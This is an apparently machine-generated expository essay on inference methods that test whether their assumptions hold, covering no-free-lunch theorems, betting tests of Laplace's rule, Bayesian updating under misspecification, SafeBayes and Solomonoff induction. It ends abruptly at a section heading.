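# Inference methods that detect when they do not apply and degrade gracefully when they fail

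## What it means for an induction rule to apply

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as from the loaves that nourished people last week to the loaf on the table, or from ten thousand labelled photographs to the next photograph. An induction rule is a procedure that turns past observations into predictions or beliefs about unobserved cases. Statistical estimators, machine-learning algorithms and rules of thumb are all induction rules. Each works on some problems and fails on others, and the failure is often hard to notice because a rule that has stopped fitting its problem still produces predictions in the usual form. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have therefore looked for reasoning systems that estimate whether their own rule suits the problem and that lose little when it does not.

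### Why no rule suits every problem

David Hume raised the difficulty in 1739. Suppose all bread of a certain look has nourished people so far, and someone concludes that the next such loaf will too. This inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, presents Hume's case against any argument for that principle as a dilemma. Reasoning from concepts alone can't establish the principle, because such reasoning proves only what no one can conceive to be false, and anyone can conceive of a change in the course of nature. Reasoning from the principle's past success assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the point in dispute. Hume did not advise people to give up induction, because he thought they are led to it by custom, a kind of natural instinct, rather than by argument.

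Hume's dilemma applies equally to every induction rule, so it doesn't help in choosing among them. In the 1990s David Wolpert compared rules with one another and proved the no-free-lunch theorems. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version small enough to count by hand. Someone eats oatmeal on three mornings and guesses each time, from the earlier mornings alone, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. A rule specifies a guess for each of the seven possible records of earlier mornings (one empty, two of one morning, four of two mornings), so there are 128 possible rules. Every rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule therefore has an error rate of one half, whether it expects the past to continue or expects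 the reverse.

Wolpert's own theorem concerns classification: an algorithm sees a sample of instances, each with a label of 0 or 1, and must then label further instances. In its exact form the possible instances are finite or countable in number, and any distribution at all may govern which of them turn up. Write p(x) for the chance that instance x carries the label 1. Now average over the ways the labels could behave, giving each p(x) a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. For every learning algorithm A, and every sample S that leaves some instances unseen,

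average over p and S of [error rate of A on instances outside S] = 1/2.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) write in *Statistical Learning Theory* that no classifier beats random guessing on unseen points when its performance is averaged over all distributions.

The theorem counts only errors outside the sample because, as Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, nobody wants to measure an algorithm's ability to reproduce its training data. The uniform averaging is more contentious. It makes the label of an unseen instance independent of the sample, so the best guess stays at fifty-fifty however much data comes in. In effect, it describes a world where learning is impossible, so all algorithms tie. Wolpert argued in its defence that as many weightings of the possible situations favour algorithm A over B as favour B over A, so anyone who prefers A must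 give a reason to think the actual weighting favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only takes the uniform average over weightings instead of situations, and that it is unclear what it would mean for the universe to assign objective probabilities to learning problems. I think most readers would agree that they are right about this, but a weaker result holds without any averaging. For every algorithm that takes only data, there is a situation in which it does badly while some other algorithm does well.

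In a standard textbook version of this result, any algorithm that sees no more than half of the possible instances has an expected error of at least a quarter in some situation where another algorithm makes no errors. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already shown in 1963 how to construct such a situation for sequences, by making each outcome the opposite of what a given prediction rule predicts. That rule is then always wrong, even though a second rule built to follow the same construction is always right.

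Rules with the same average error can differ in how badly they do in the worst case, which matters if a system is meant to fail mildly. In the oatmeal example, a forecaster who says "one half" every morning has an error of exactly one half in all eight histories, while a rule that makes firm guesses ranges from perfect in one history to wholly wrong in another.

### Models and local facts

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the weaker result and deny that it undermines the standard algorithms. The theorems treat a learning algorithm as a function of data alone, but many algorithms take a second input, a model, which the user supplies. One of their examples is empirical risk minimisation. It takes a sample and a hypothesis class (the set of possible explanations or predictors that a learner considers) and picks the member of the class with the fewest errors on the sample. Suppose the class F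 is finite and n examples come independently from one fixed distribution. Then, whatever that distribution is,

expected error of the chosen predictor ≤ error of the best predictor in F + √(ln|F| / 2n).

With a thousand candidates and a thousand examples, the extra term is about 0.06, and increasing the number of candidates to a million raises it only to 0.08. The procedure that picks the predictor with the most errors obeys a mirror-image bound and ends up near the worst member of F. Relative to a given class, minimising errors therefore has a justification that maximising them lacks. This does not contradict Wolpert's average, because under uniform averaging the best and worst members of F both have error rates near one half, so choosing the best gains little.

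The bound also shows where the rule can fail to apply. It guarantees a result close to the best in F, which is of little use if every hypothesis in F predicts poorly. A hypothesis class is misspecified when it does not contain the process that generates the data. Empirical risk minimisation can still work under misspecification if some hypothesis in the class predicts well, but Bayesian updating sometimes fails even then. The bound also assumes that all examples, past and future, come from the same distribution. It therefore does not apply under distribution shift, when later data differ in distribution from the training data, even if F was an excellent choice.

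Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that the case of neural networks is less clear. A large network can represent almost any function, so its hypothesis class rules out very little. Whether it succeeds depends in large part on how the training procedure searches that class, so there is no short list of assumptions to inspect.

The philosopher John Norton goes further and gives up general rules altogether. His slogan in *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021) is "All induction is local", and his leading example is Marie Curie's work on radium. She extracted a few tenths of a gram from several tons of ore residue, and concluded from the crystals of that one supply that radium chloride always crystallises in the same form as barium chloride. The schema "some As are B, so all As are B" cannot explain why this inference was good, since it would also have let her conclude that all radium chloride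 is in Paris. A fact about crystals justified the inference: each crystalline substance generally has a single characteristic form.

The word "generally" allows for the known exception of substances that crystallise in more than one form, as carbon does in graphite and diamond. A chemist can therefore use the fact that supports the inference to see how it might fail and what to investigate. Norton disagrees with Sterkenburg and Grünwald about whether a general procedure, Bayesian or otherwise, can be sound everywhere once someone supplies the right local assumptions. On either view, judging whether a rule applies in practice means examining the local assumption. Norton's version has the advantage that the investigator looks for that assumption outside the data set.

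### Rule, test and fallback

Norton distinguishes the question of which inductive inferences are sound from the question of how anyone can know that a given one is sound. Which inferences are sound depends on the facts, whether or not anyone knows them. So everyone might trust a rule that fails, or be unable to tell that a rule applies.

An applicability test is an attempt, by a reasoning system or on its behalf, to find out whether the conditions its induction rule needs hold on the present problem. If the test fails, the system uses a fallback, such as switching to a more cautious rule, declining to answer or asking for help. The test and fallback are meant to produce graceful degradation, meaning that performance worsens by a limited amount instead of collapsing when the rule's assumptions do not hold.

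A test of whether a rule applies can err in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the test rejects a rule that applies, and a missed failure occurs when it accepts a rule that does not. Either error is easy to avoid alone, since a test that always rejects the rule has no missed failures and one that always accepts it has no false alarms. If the fallback is to abstain from answering, false alarms visibly reduce coverage, the share of questions the system answers.

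### A coin that alternates

Laplace's rule, after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is about as simple as induction rules get. It gives heads on the next toss the probability

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

The forecasts are exactly right if someone picks the coin's bias at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and then tosses the coin independently each time. Under those conditions the order of past results carries no information, and the rule ignores it.

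Now suppose the tosses alternate, HTHTHT and so on. The successive forecasts for heads are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7, and they approach 1/2 as the sequence continues. The forecasts never reflect the alternation, however long the sequence, because the rule uses only the counts of heads and tails.

Two common measures of performance, regret and calibration, can miss this. Regret is how much worse a learner has done than the best fixed alternative in a comparison set, judged in hindsight. If one turns the forecasts into guesses and breaks ties in favour of heads, the rule guesses heads every time and makes 50 errors in 100 tosses. Its regret is zero against a comparison set of "always heads" and "always tails", but 50 if the set also includes "alternate, starting with heads". Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, a calibrated learner's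 70 percent forecasts come true about 70 percent of the time. After the first hundred tosses, all the rule's forecasts lie between 50 and 51 percent and heads comes up half the time, so a check that groups similar forecasts will find nearly perfect calibration.

A betting test does better. The idea goes back to Jean Ville's 1939 thesis. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) describes a bettor who starts with one unit of capital, bets at the rates the probabilities imply, never risks more than he has, and discredits the probabilities by making money against them. Here the bettor suspects that the coin alternates, so before each toss after the first he puts 0.8 of his capital on "the next toss differs from the last" and 0.2 on "it is the same". At the rule's odds, a stake on a result to which the rule gave probability p pays back the stake divided by p, so each time the coin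 alternates, his capital is multiplied by 0.8/p. This factor is a likelihood ratio, the bettor's probability for what happened divided by the rule's. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) calls the likelihood ratio the obvious bet when both sets of probabilities are known.

| Toss | Result | Rule's probability for that result | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 1/2 | no bet | 1.00 |
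| 2 | T | 1/3 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 3 | H | 1/2 | 1.60 | 3.84 |
| 4 | T | 2/5 | 2.00 | 7.68 |
| 5 | H | 1/2 | 1.60 | 12.29 |
| 6 | T | 3/7 | 1.87 | 22.94 |
| 7 | H | 1/2 | 1.60 | 36.70 |
| 8 | T | 4/9 | 1.80 | 66.06 |
| 9 | H | 1/2 | 1.60 | 105.70 |

On his eighth bet his capital passes 100, reaching about 106. Ville's inequality limits how likely this is if the rule's forecasts are right. As *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) states it, the chance that the capital ever reaches a level η is at most the starting capital divided by η, provided the bets are fair or worse for the bettor. The bound holds here because, if the forecasts are right, each bet leaves his expected capital unchanged, so it is still 1 if he plans to stop on reaching 100. If the chance of reaching 100 were greater than 1 percent, the expectation would exceed 1. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance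 of ever being false, so nobody has to fix the number of tosses beforehand and the test can run for as long as the rule is in use.

If the system abstains on every toss after the alarm, it will have forecast nine of the first hundred tosses, a coverage of 9 percent. That is low for a sequence so easy to predict, and a better fallback would need some information about what went wrong.

The same bettor fails on the sequence HHTTHHTT and so on. Laplace's rule misses this pattern too, but each toss differs from its predecessor only about half the time. His capital goes to 0.30, 0.96 and 0.48 on the first three bets, stands at 0.41 after eight, and shrinks towards zero without ever getting back to 1, so he never raises an alarm. A different bettor, who puts 0.8 on "the next toss differs from the one two before", passes 100 on his eighth bet here but would lose heavily on HTHTHT. If the starting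 capital is split equally between the two bettors, their combined capital passes 100 at the eleventh toss on either sequence, one or two tosses later than the better-suited bettor would alone.

Adding bettors cannot make a test cover every failure, so a test finds only the failures it bets on. Ville also proved, as *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) recounts, that for every event of probability zero there is a betting strategy whose capital grows without limit if the event occurs. Each pattern of this kind therefore has a bettor who would catch it. But under Laplace's rule each individual infinite sequence of tosses has probability zero, and a bettor who caught them all would be certain to get rich in a fair game, which Ville's inequality rules out.

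### Testing the test

A test is itself an inference and has its own assumptions. The alternation bettor assumes that if Laplace's rule fails, it fails by alternation. One could test that assumption too, but the new test would need its own list of things to look for. Fauriat (2026) makes the point more generally in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, an essay whose prose its author says a language model generated. Fauriat argues that any procedure for deciding whether a choice of variables and models is adequate works from a finite specification of what to check, so one must then decide whether that specification is adequate.

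Fauriat's own example is a turkey that a farmer feeds every morning. The turkey is most confident of being fed again just before it is killed for the holiday, and nothing in its record of feedings could have warned it. The coin's record, by contrast, contained evidence of alternation from the start, but Laplace's rule discarded that evidence by keeping only counts. A test with different assumptions from the rule's can detect this kind of failure, but not one that leaves no trace until it happens.

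The regress also affects a test's missed failures more than its false alarms. The bettor could hold false alarms to 1 percent without a theory of how the rule might fail, because that bound depends only on the forecasts he was testing. No comparable bound covers missed failures. Choosing a fallback after an alarm is another induction. For example, a system that switches to "the next toss will differ" relies on the alternation continuing.

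The same regress threatens the justification of the rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald grant that a guarantee relative to a model leaves the model to be justified, usually by some earlier induction, and that this soon leads back to Hume's problem of induction. They doubt that Norton escapes the regress, since the facts he uses to warrant inductions need support as well. Norton replies in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024) that the facts of a science support one another in a tangled and "benignly circular" structure with no bottom layer, and Norton (2025) still holds that his theory evades the problem. That may be true of chemistry, where a claim about crystals can be checked against many independent findings, but a learning algorithm with a single stream of data has far less to check its conclusions against.

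In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, announced grants to 37 teams in *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Percy Liang of Stanford University led one of the projects, *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, which had a recommended grant of $255,160. Its premise was that most systems cannot detect when their assumptions have failed, and that they keep predicting anyway. Training would aim for good performance on every distribution within a "safe" family, instead of on one target distribution, and other methods would try to recover the process behind the data from partial supervision. While the system ran, tests would look for violations of the assumptions behind either method and "trigger a reasonable fallback". The proposal's abstract doesn't name a particular test or fallback, and which fallback is reasonable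 depends on what the system can still rely on after an assumption fails.

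## Bayesian updating when the model is wrong

Philosophers and statisticians often hold up Bayesian updating as the standard of rational belief. The reasoner starts with a hypothesis class and gives each hypothesis in it a prior probability. As data arrive, the reasoner multiplies each prior by the hypothesis's likelihood, meaning the probability of the data under that hypothesis, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

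posterior of h = (prior of h × likelihood of h) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses).

Laplace's rule comes from applying Bayes' rule to a coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior over the bias. The denominator in Bayes' rule is tiny if every hypothesis predicted the data badly. But the denominator is the same for every hypothesis, so the posterior probabilities only compare the hypotheses with one another and can't be used to tell whether all of them have failed.

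### Certainty about the wrong coin

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate Bayesian updating under a wrong model with two initially equally probable hypotheses, that a coin's probability of heads is 0.2 and that it is 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.6 and a hundred tosses give 60 heads. The odds for 0.8 are then 4 to the power 20, about a trillion to one, even though a coin with that probability would land heads 60 times or fewer in only about four of every million such runs.

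Log-loss makes the comparison clearer. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is better. Over these hundred tosses, with logarithms to base 2, the totals are:

| Probability given to heads on every toss | Total log-loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 152 |
| 0.8 | 112 |
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 97 |

The 40-bit gap between the hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8 is a likelihood ratio of about a trillion to one. But the favored hypothesis still predicts worse than assigning a probability of one half every time, without learning from the data.

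If the coin is fair, the two hypotheses are equally wrong, but the posterior often strongly favours one of them. In about 37 percent of runs of a hundred fair tosses, the number of heads differs from 50 by five or more, which is enough to produce odds of at least a million to one for one hypothesis over the other.

Adding hypotheses helps if one of them is good. If the reasoner had reserved a thousandth of the prior for a bias of 0.6, that hypothesis would have ended up about 70 times as probable as a bias of 0.8. This only protects against alternatives that someone thought to include, which is why Solomonoff induction includes every computable process and infra-Bayesianism allows hypotheses that describe the world only in part.

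### The forecaster's view of his own calibration

A Bayesian forecaster can keep a record of how his forecasts turn out. The difficulty is that his own probabilities already contain a verdict on that record. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a forecaster who states each day the probability of rain on the next, knowing everything that has happened so far. The forecaster is coherent: his probabilities obey the laws of probability, so nobody can devise a set of bets at his odds that is certain to lose him money. Someone then picks out days on which to check him, by any method at all, so long as the decision to include a day uses only what the forecaster knew when he made the forecast. If the selection goes on for ever, then, with probability 1 by the forecaster's own lights,

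(share of selected days with rain) − (average forecast for those days) → 0.

The proof uses the same fair-game property as the betting tests of Laplace's rule. Each day's error is 1 for rain or 0 for no rain, minus the forecast. Given what the forecaster knew, he expects this error to be zero. If the error on the nth selected day is divided by n and added to a running total, the total is a fair game under the forecaster's probabilities. Its variance never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or π²/24. A fair game with bounded variance converges, and a standard lemma then implies that the average error shrinks to zero.

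This property is strong because one can choose which days to check. Dawid illustrated a weak check with Laplace's rule, which looks calibrated on almost any sequence if one checks all the tosses together. Checking only the tosses that follow a head reveals much more. On the alternating coin, the rule's forecasts for those tosses approach one half, but none of them lands heads.

Suppose 80 percent of daily temperatures have exceeded values that the forecaster gave even odds of being exceeded. Under his own probabilities, past and future results are independent tosses of a fair coin, so he has to regard the record as an extraordinary fluke. He also cannot correct himself, say by announcing 20 percent whenever he would have said 30, because he would then have two probabilities for one event on the same information. Dawid found this hard to accept, since real forecasters are often miscalibrated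 and a sensible person should not give zero probability to something that may well happen. He concluded that a forecaster should hold his own distribution as tentatively as he would a piece of diagnostic software and replace it when it conflicts with the facts. Dawid admitted that doing so is incoherent and that nothing guarantees better forecasts afterwards.

Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, accepted the theorem but did not consider it a problem. He argued that to have such a distribution, one must have anticipated every possible future observation and discovery and decided how to respond to each. Someone who had done that would already have decided what to believe after a bad run, and would have no reason to change the plan when one came. Also, no finite run contradicts a claim about an infinite limit. This argument works as a defence of an ideal reasoner, but Kadane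 also thought that no human could plan so completely, and a forecaster who has not done so is using an incomplete model.

Dawid had left open whether some coherent distribution might be calibrated on every possible sequence. Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can be. For any forecaster, he constructed weather that depends on the forecasts. When the forecaster gives rain a probability x of at most one half, it rains with probability x + ½; when x is higher, it rains with probability 1 − x. It then rains on 80 percent of the days for which he said 30 percent, and on 30 percent of those for which he said 70. The construction is close to Putnam's. Real weather does not respond to forecasts in this way, but the example shows that the certainty in Dawid's theorem is a belief that comes with the model and so cannot be evidence for it.

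### The charge of arrogance

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, used a related family of theorems to object to Bayesianism itself. These theorems imply that a Bayesian is certain, before seeing any data, that their beliefs will converge to the truth. Take the hypothesis that an endless sequence of 0s and 1s contains only finitely many 1s. Belot considers a reasoner who is open-minded about it, meaning that after any finite record, some further data would raise its probability to at least a half and other data would lower it below a half. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* explains that the sequences on which this reasoner reaches the truth form a meagre set, which is a countable union of sets that further data could always rule out, whatever the record so far. Meagre sets are small in a topological sense, so in that sense failure is typical, yet the reasoner must give it probability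 zero.

It is doubtful that topological smallness should worry anyone. The sequences in which 1s have a long-run frequency of one half also form a meagre set, yet anyone tossing a fair coin should expect to get one of them. Huttegger similarly argued that topology and probability are separate subjects, and that convergence to the truth about observations is a minimum requirement for learning from experience. Zaffora Blando adds that Belot's complaint does not apply to simpler questions. If the reasoner is estimating a continuous quantity, such as a temperature that each new digit of data pins down more closely, and the prior gives every finite record of data positive probability, then the estimates converge on every sequence. But she shows that every sufficiently complex class of questions includes some to which the complaint applies.

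Other replies change the rules for probabilities. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, pointed out that the argument needs countable additivity, and that a Bayesian who drops it may doubt his own convergence. Countable additivity is the rule that, for a countable list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. However, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, showed that the modest beliefs Elga and others proposed can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. Brian Weatherson, in *For Bayesians Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, proposed representing beliefs by sets of probabilities instead of single numbers. These replies concern what a reasoner may believe about the infinite future, so they don't help a statistician check whether a model fits a hundred observations.

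### Simulating data from the fitted model

Statisticians mostly answer that question with methods outside the updating rule. According to Dawid, George Box argued in 1980 that scientists should build one Bayesian model after another, testing each against the facts and replacing it when it no longer describes them. The posterior predictive check is now a common form of this test. The analyst draws a hypothesis from the posterior, simulates a data set as large as the real one, and repeats this many times. If a feature of the real data lies far outside the range of the simulations, the model cannot reproduce it. In the two-hypothesis coin example, nearly every simulated run would contain between 68 and 92 heads, while the real run contained 60.

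The analyst has to choose which feature to check, and a poor choice can miss the model's failure. Suppose the analyst applies Laplace's rule to a hundred tosses that alternate between heads and tails. Simulations from the posterior contain about 50 heads, as does the real sequence, so a check on the number of heads passes. A check on the number of changes from one toss to the next fails, because the simulations have about 50 and the data have 99. These checks also tend to be lenient, because the analyst uses the same data to fit the model and to test it.

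Statisticians disagree about whether checking and revising a model counts as Bayesian. The hypothesis class does not include "none of the above", so Bayes's rule does not determine what to believe after a failed check. Dawid thought that revision was both unavoidable and incoherent. On Kadane's account, a reasoner who had thought of everything would never need it. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi have since defended the checks by giving up the idea that all statistical inference is updating. They treat the posterior as something the analyst deduces from an assumed model, and the check as an attempt to refute that model, much as an experimenter might try to refute a theory. This seems the better description of the work, since people cannot think of every possible model. But it leaves the analyst's choice of a replacement model without a Bayesian justification, which is a loss for anyone who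 wanted one rule for all inference.

Tests can also reject too many models, since almost every model is false in some respect and a large enough sample will show it. Shalizi's notebook entry *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) recommends an index, devised by Bruce Lindsay and Liawei Liu, that grades a model by the number of observations needed to detect that it is false. Suppose a model says a coin has a bias of 0.8, and the test should have a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of catching an error. The test needs about 36 tosses if the true bias is 0.6, but about 3,200 if it is 0.78. In the second case, an analyst with a few hundred tosses may as well keep the model. Shalizi still lists hypothesis testing in misspecified models, and the interpretation of their parameters, as topics he wants to understand better.

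### Giving the data less weight

After a failed check the analyst needs another model, and the check doesn't supply one. Peter Grünwald's Safe Bayesian method, or SafeBayes, keeps the model and reduces the influence of the data. It raises the likelihood to a power η (eta), which he calls the learning rate:

posterior of h ∝ prior of h × (likelihood of h)^η.

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayes, and with η = 0 the prior never changes. In the coin example, an η of ¼ cuts the evidence from 40 bits to 10 and the odds from a trillion to one to about a thousand to one, as if every four tosses counted as one.

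That makes the reasoner less sure of a bad hypothesis, but it does not yet explain how a lower η could improve predictions. If a coin is fair and a reasoner is evenly split between biases of 0.2 and 0.8, the reasoner correctly gives heads a probability of one half, for a log-loss of 1 bit per toss. Either hypothesis alone would average 1.32 bits. With only two hypotheses the even split doesn't last, because the posterior soon shifts heavily toward one or the other. In a larger class, the posterior can stay spread for a long time over hypotheses that predict badly individually but well when mixed. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in the journal version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use the term hypercompression for cases where the mixture achieves a lower total log-loss on the data than the best single hypothesis in the class.

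Hypercompression is useful when only log-loss matters, but it can be harmful for other purposes, because a mixture may have an excellent log-loss while the hypotheses in it are badly wrong about, say, the average value of the next observation. It also explains how Bayesian inference can fail despite a well-known guarantee. A result that goes back to Andrew Barron implies that, for independent data from a fixed source, the Bayesian mixture's average log-loss ends up at most slightly above that of the best hypothesis, even if the model is wrong. A mixture of bad hypotheses can satisfy this guarantee just as well as a posterior concentrated on the best one.

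SafeBayes chooses η from the data, as follows.

1. Take a grid of values for η, such as 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2^(−8).
2. For each value, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the posterior with that η from the observations so far.
3. Compute the log-loss of every hypothesis on the new observation, and average these losses over the posterior.
4. Add up the averages, and pick the η with the smallest total (the largest such η if there is a tie).

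The average in step 3 is the expected loss from predicting with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. Ordinary Bayes instead averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm. For the person split between two coins, ordinary Bayes gives a loss of 1 bit, while the randomised prediction gives an expected loss of 1.32 bits. The two losses are nearly equal if the posterior sits on hypotheses that make similar predictions, but they differ when a good forecast depends on mixing hypotheses. Choosing η by ordinary Bayesian means therefore fails, because that criterion favours hypercompression and selects values close to 1. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that SafeBayes selects an η far below 1 only if the ordinary posterior has failed to concentrate, so one can loosely regard it as a predictive check with a fallback.

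When η is small enough, updating with the reduced likelihood is mathematically the same as ordinary updating in a different model, where the true distribution takes the place of the original class's best hypothesis. This justifies the reduced likelihood because the usual convergence theorems apply to that model, although learning takes roughly 1/η times as long. Grünwald proved in 2012 that SafeBayes finds the best hypothesis in the class if the prior gives enough weight to its neighbourhood and no hypothesis makes any outcome more than a fixed number of times as probable as another hypothesis does. (The proof uses the average of the successive posteriors instead of the last one.) Ordinary regression with bell-shaped noise breaks this limit on the ratios, so for regression the evidence has to come from experiments.

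### What a few easy points did to a regression

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment has a single thing wrong with it. The task is to predict a number y from 50 inputs. In the clean version, the inputs of every data point are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and

y = 0.1 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise,

where the noise has a variance of 1/40. In the corrupted version, a fair coin decides what kind of point comes next. On one side of the coin the point is "easy", with y and all the inputs exactly zero. On the other the formula holds with a noise variance of 1/20, so the variance still averages 1/40. The reasoner's class consists of linear models that use none of the inputs, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Each of them assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere, which is false for the corrupted data. Otherwise the class is ideal: the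 model with four inputs contains the true formula, and the easy points lie exactly on it.

With clean data, ordinary Bayes settled on the right model and predicted well. With corrupted data, it put its weight on models with many useless inputs and overestimated the accuracy of its predictions. According to the 2014 version, its squared error averaged about three times the best achievable up to a hundred observations. It eventually recovered, but this took far more data when the models could include up to 100 inputs instead of 50. With clean data, the extra inputs made almost no difference.

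The easy points harm inference through hypercompression, which occurs when a mixture of models predicts the data better than the best single model in the class. Regressions with many inputs disagree with one another in most places but agree where all the inputs are zero. Mixing them gives a forecast that is narrow at the easy points and wide elsewhere, which imitates the uneven noise that no single model in the class allows. In the run that Grünwald and van Ommen plotted, the mixture's lead over the best single hypothesis after about 90 observations was so large that the Bayesian's own prior and model gave it a probability below e^(−30), less than one in ten trillion. The posterior does not show this warning sign. Grünwald and van Ommen could compute it because they had designed the data and knew the best hypothesis, which an analyst normally does not.

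SafeBayes chose values of η well below 1 (about 0.4 in a similar experiment with polynomials and 100 data points) and converged quickly on the four-input model. It needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy as it did with clean data, which is as good as one could expect when half of the points carry hardly any information. On clean data it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

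In a variant that always used all 50 inputs, SafeBayes surprisingly did better than Bayes even on clean data. The true coefficients were much smaller than the prior implied, so more cautious updating helped. When the coefficients were drawn from the prior, SafeBayes usually picked an η of ½ or ¼ and did only slightly worse than Bayes. So if the model is adequate, the method gets close to the results of ordinary Bayes, though it doesn't always return to η = 1.

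Grünwald and van Ommen call their corrupted data "evilly chosen". Their experiments used finite samples, so they could not prove that Bayes would keep going wrong however much data it received. The effect shrinks but does not disappear if the easy points have a little noise. One prior from the literature worked when half the points were easy but failed when the share was somewhat higher. Standard model-selection methods, including cross-validation, also had severe problems. There is some evidence from real data too. Rianne de Heide found that ordinary Bayes overfitted daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and air-pollution readings from London, and that SafeBayes did substantially better on both.

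According to the paper's supplement, the method cannot address some misspecification, and the alternating coin shows why. The posterior behind Laplace's rule converges on a bias of one half, the best in its class, so the randomised loss gives no reason to lower η, and SafeBayes soon settles on η = 1. SafeBayes helps a reasoner find the best hypothesis in the class but does not warn when that hypothesis is poor.

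### Good predictions, wrong causes

A hypothesis that predicts well may still be wrong about what the reasoner wants to know. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* discusses this problem when the quantity of interest is a latent variable, which the data never show directly. In his example, an analyst infers how much people value different drinks from what they buy. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but nobody recorded the temperature. The analyst may then attribute the preference to some other variable that happened to vary with the weather, or estimate the drinks' values as more alike than they are, so that random choice can account for the variation. The model still predicts purchases well under similar conditions, and could pass a predictive check on them, even though its estimates of what people value are systematically off.

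More data of the same kind would not correct this. Steinhardt distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model follows the noise in a small sample, with the example of a straight line fitted to a curve. If y = x² exactly and the data cover x from 0 to 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and is never off by more than 1/6. If the data cover x from 2 to 3, the best line has a slope of 5. The curve has no single true slope, even though both estimates are precise and give decent predictions where the data lie.

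Steinhardt cares about this partly because of proposals to have AI systems infer human values, a latent variable, from behaviour. He suggests trusting an inferred quantity only to the extent that it yields good predictions across many different situations, including ones that could have occurred but did not. A line fitted between 0 and 1 fails that standard because it predicts about 2.8 at x = 3, where the correct value is 9. A commenter on the post correctly objected that a capable learner would try other curves and find the quadratic, but doing so would not recover a temperature that nobody recorded. Steinhardt concedes that it is unclear how to train a model to meet his standard, since there is no training data from situations that did not occur.

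## Solomonoff induction outside its assumptions

Bayesian updating can go badly wrong when the hypothesis class leaves out the process that generates the data. One remedy is to widen the class until it leaves out almost nothing. Ray Solomonoff proposed the best-known version in 1964, in which the hypotheses are all the programs a computer can run. This class covers any world that some program could simulate, including worlds with random events.

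### The mixture over programs

Take a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, which reads the program as a string of bits and prints bits one at a time. Solomonoff's predictor, usually called M, gives a string x the weight

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over the programs p whose output begins with x.

M(x) is the chance that the machine's output would begin with x if it were fed coin tosses instead of a program. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) / M(x). Each observed bit rules out the programs that printed something else, as in ordinary Bayesian updating. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of its weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, see this as combining Occam's preference for simple theories with Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the data. M would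 soon learn the alternating coin that Laplace's rule failed to predict, and also the sequence HHTTHHTT, because each has a very short program that prints it.

Suppose a program without randomness generates the data, and the shortest such program has K bits. Then

sum over all bits of (1 − probability M gave to the actual bit) ≤ K × ln 2.

That one program contributes 2^(−K) to M at every stage, so M's probability for the whole record never falls below 2^(−K). M's total log-loss is therefore at most K bits, however long the sequence is. The bound follows because 1 − a is at most −ln a for any probability a.

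For a program of 1,000 bits (about 125 typed characters), the total error is at most 693. M can give the actual bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, since each time adds at least one bit of log-loss. It can give the actual bit less than 90 percent at most about 6,600 times. These numbers are tiny in a sequence of a billion bits. But for a program of one megabyte, the bound on total error is about 5.5 million.

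A similar result holds for random processes, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The expected squared differences between M's probabilities and the true ones add up to less than K ln 2 plus a constant. If K is 1,000 bits and we ignore the constant, the expected number of times M's probabilities are off by 0.1 or more is at most about 69,300.

Neither bound limits when the errors occur. A short program can print a billion zeros and then switch to the digits of pi, and M could not predict the switch from the zeros. Rathmanner and Hutter also give a bound on future errors, which depends on how many extra bits it takes to describe the true process once the past is known. If the data repeat one image that takes a million bits to describe, the original bound allows nearly 700,000 errors, but after one complete copy the bound on future errors is small.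 If the future is unlike the past, the bound on future errors is hardly better than the original, so it measures how much the past helps but does not solve Hume's problem of induction.

### Worlds that contain the predictor

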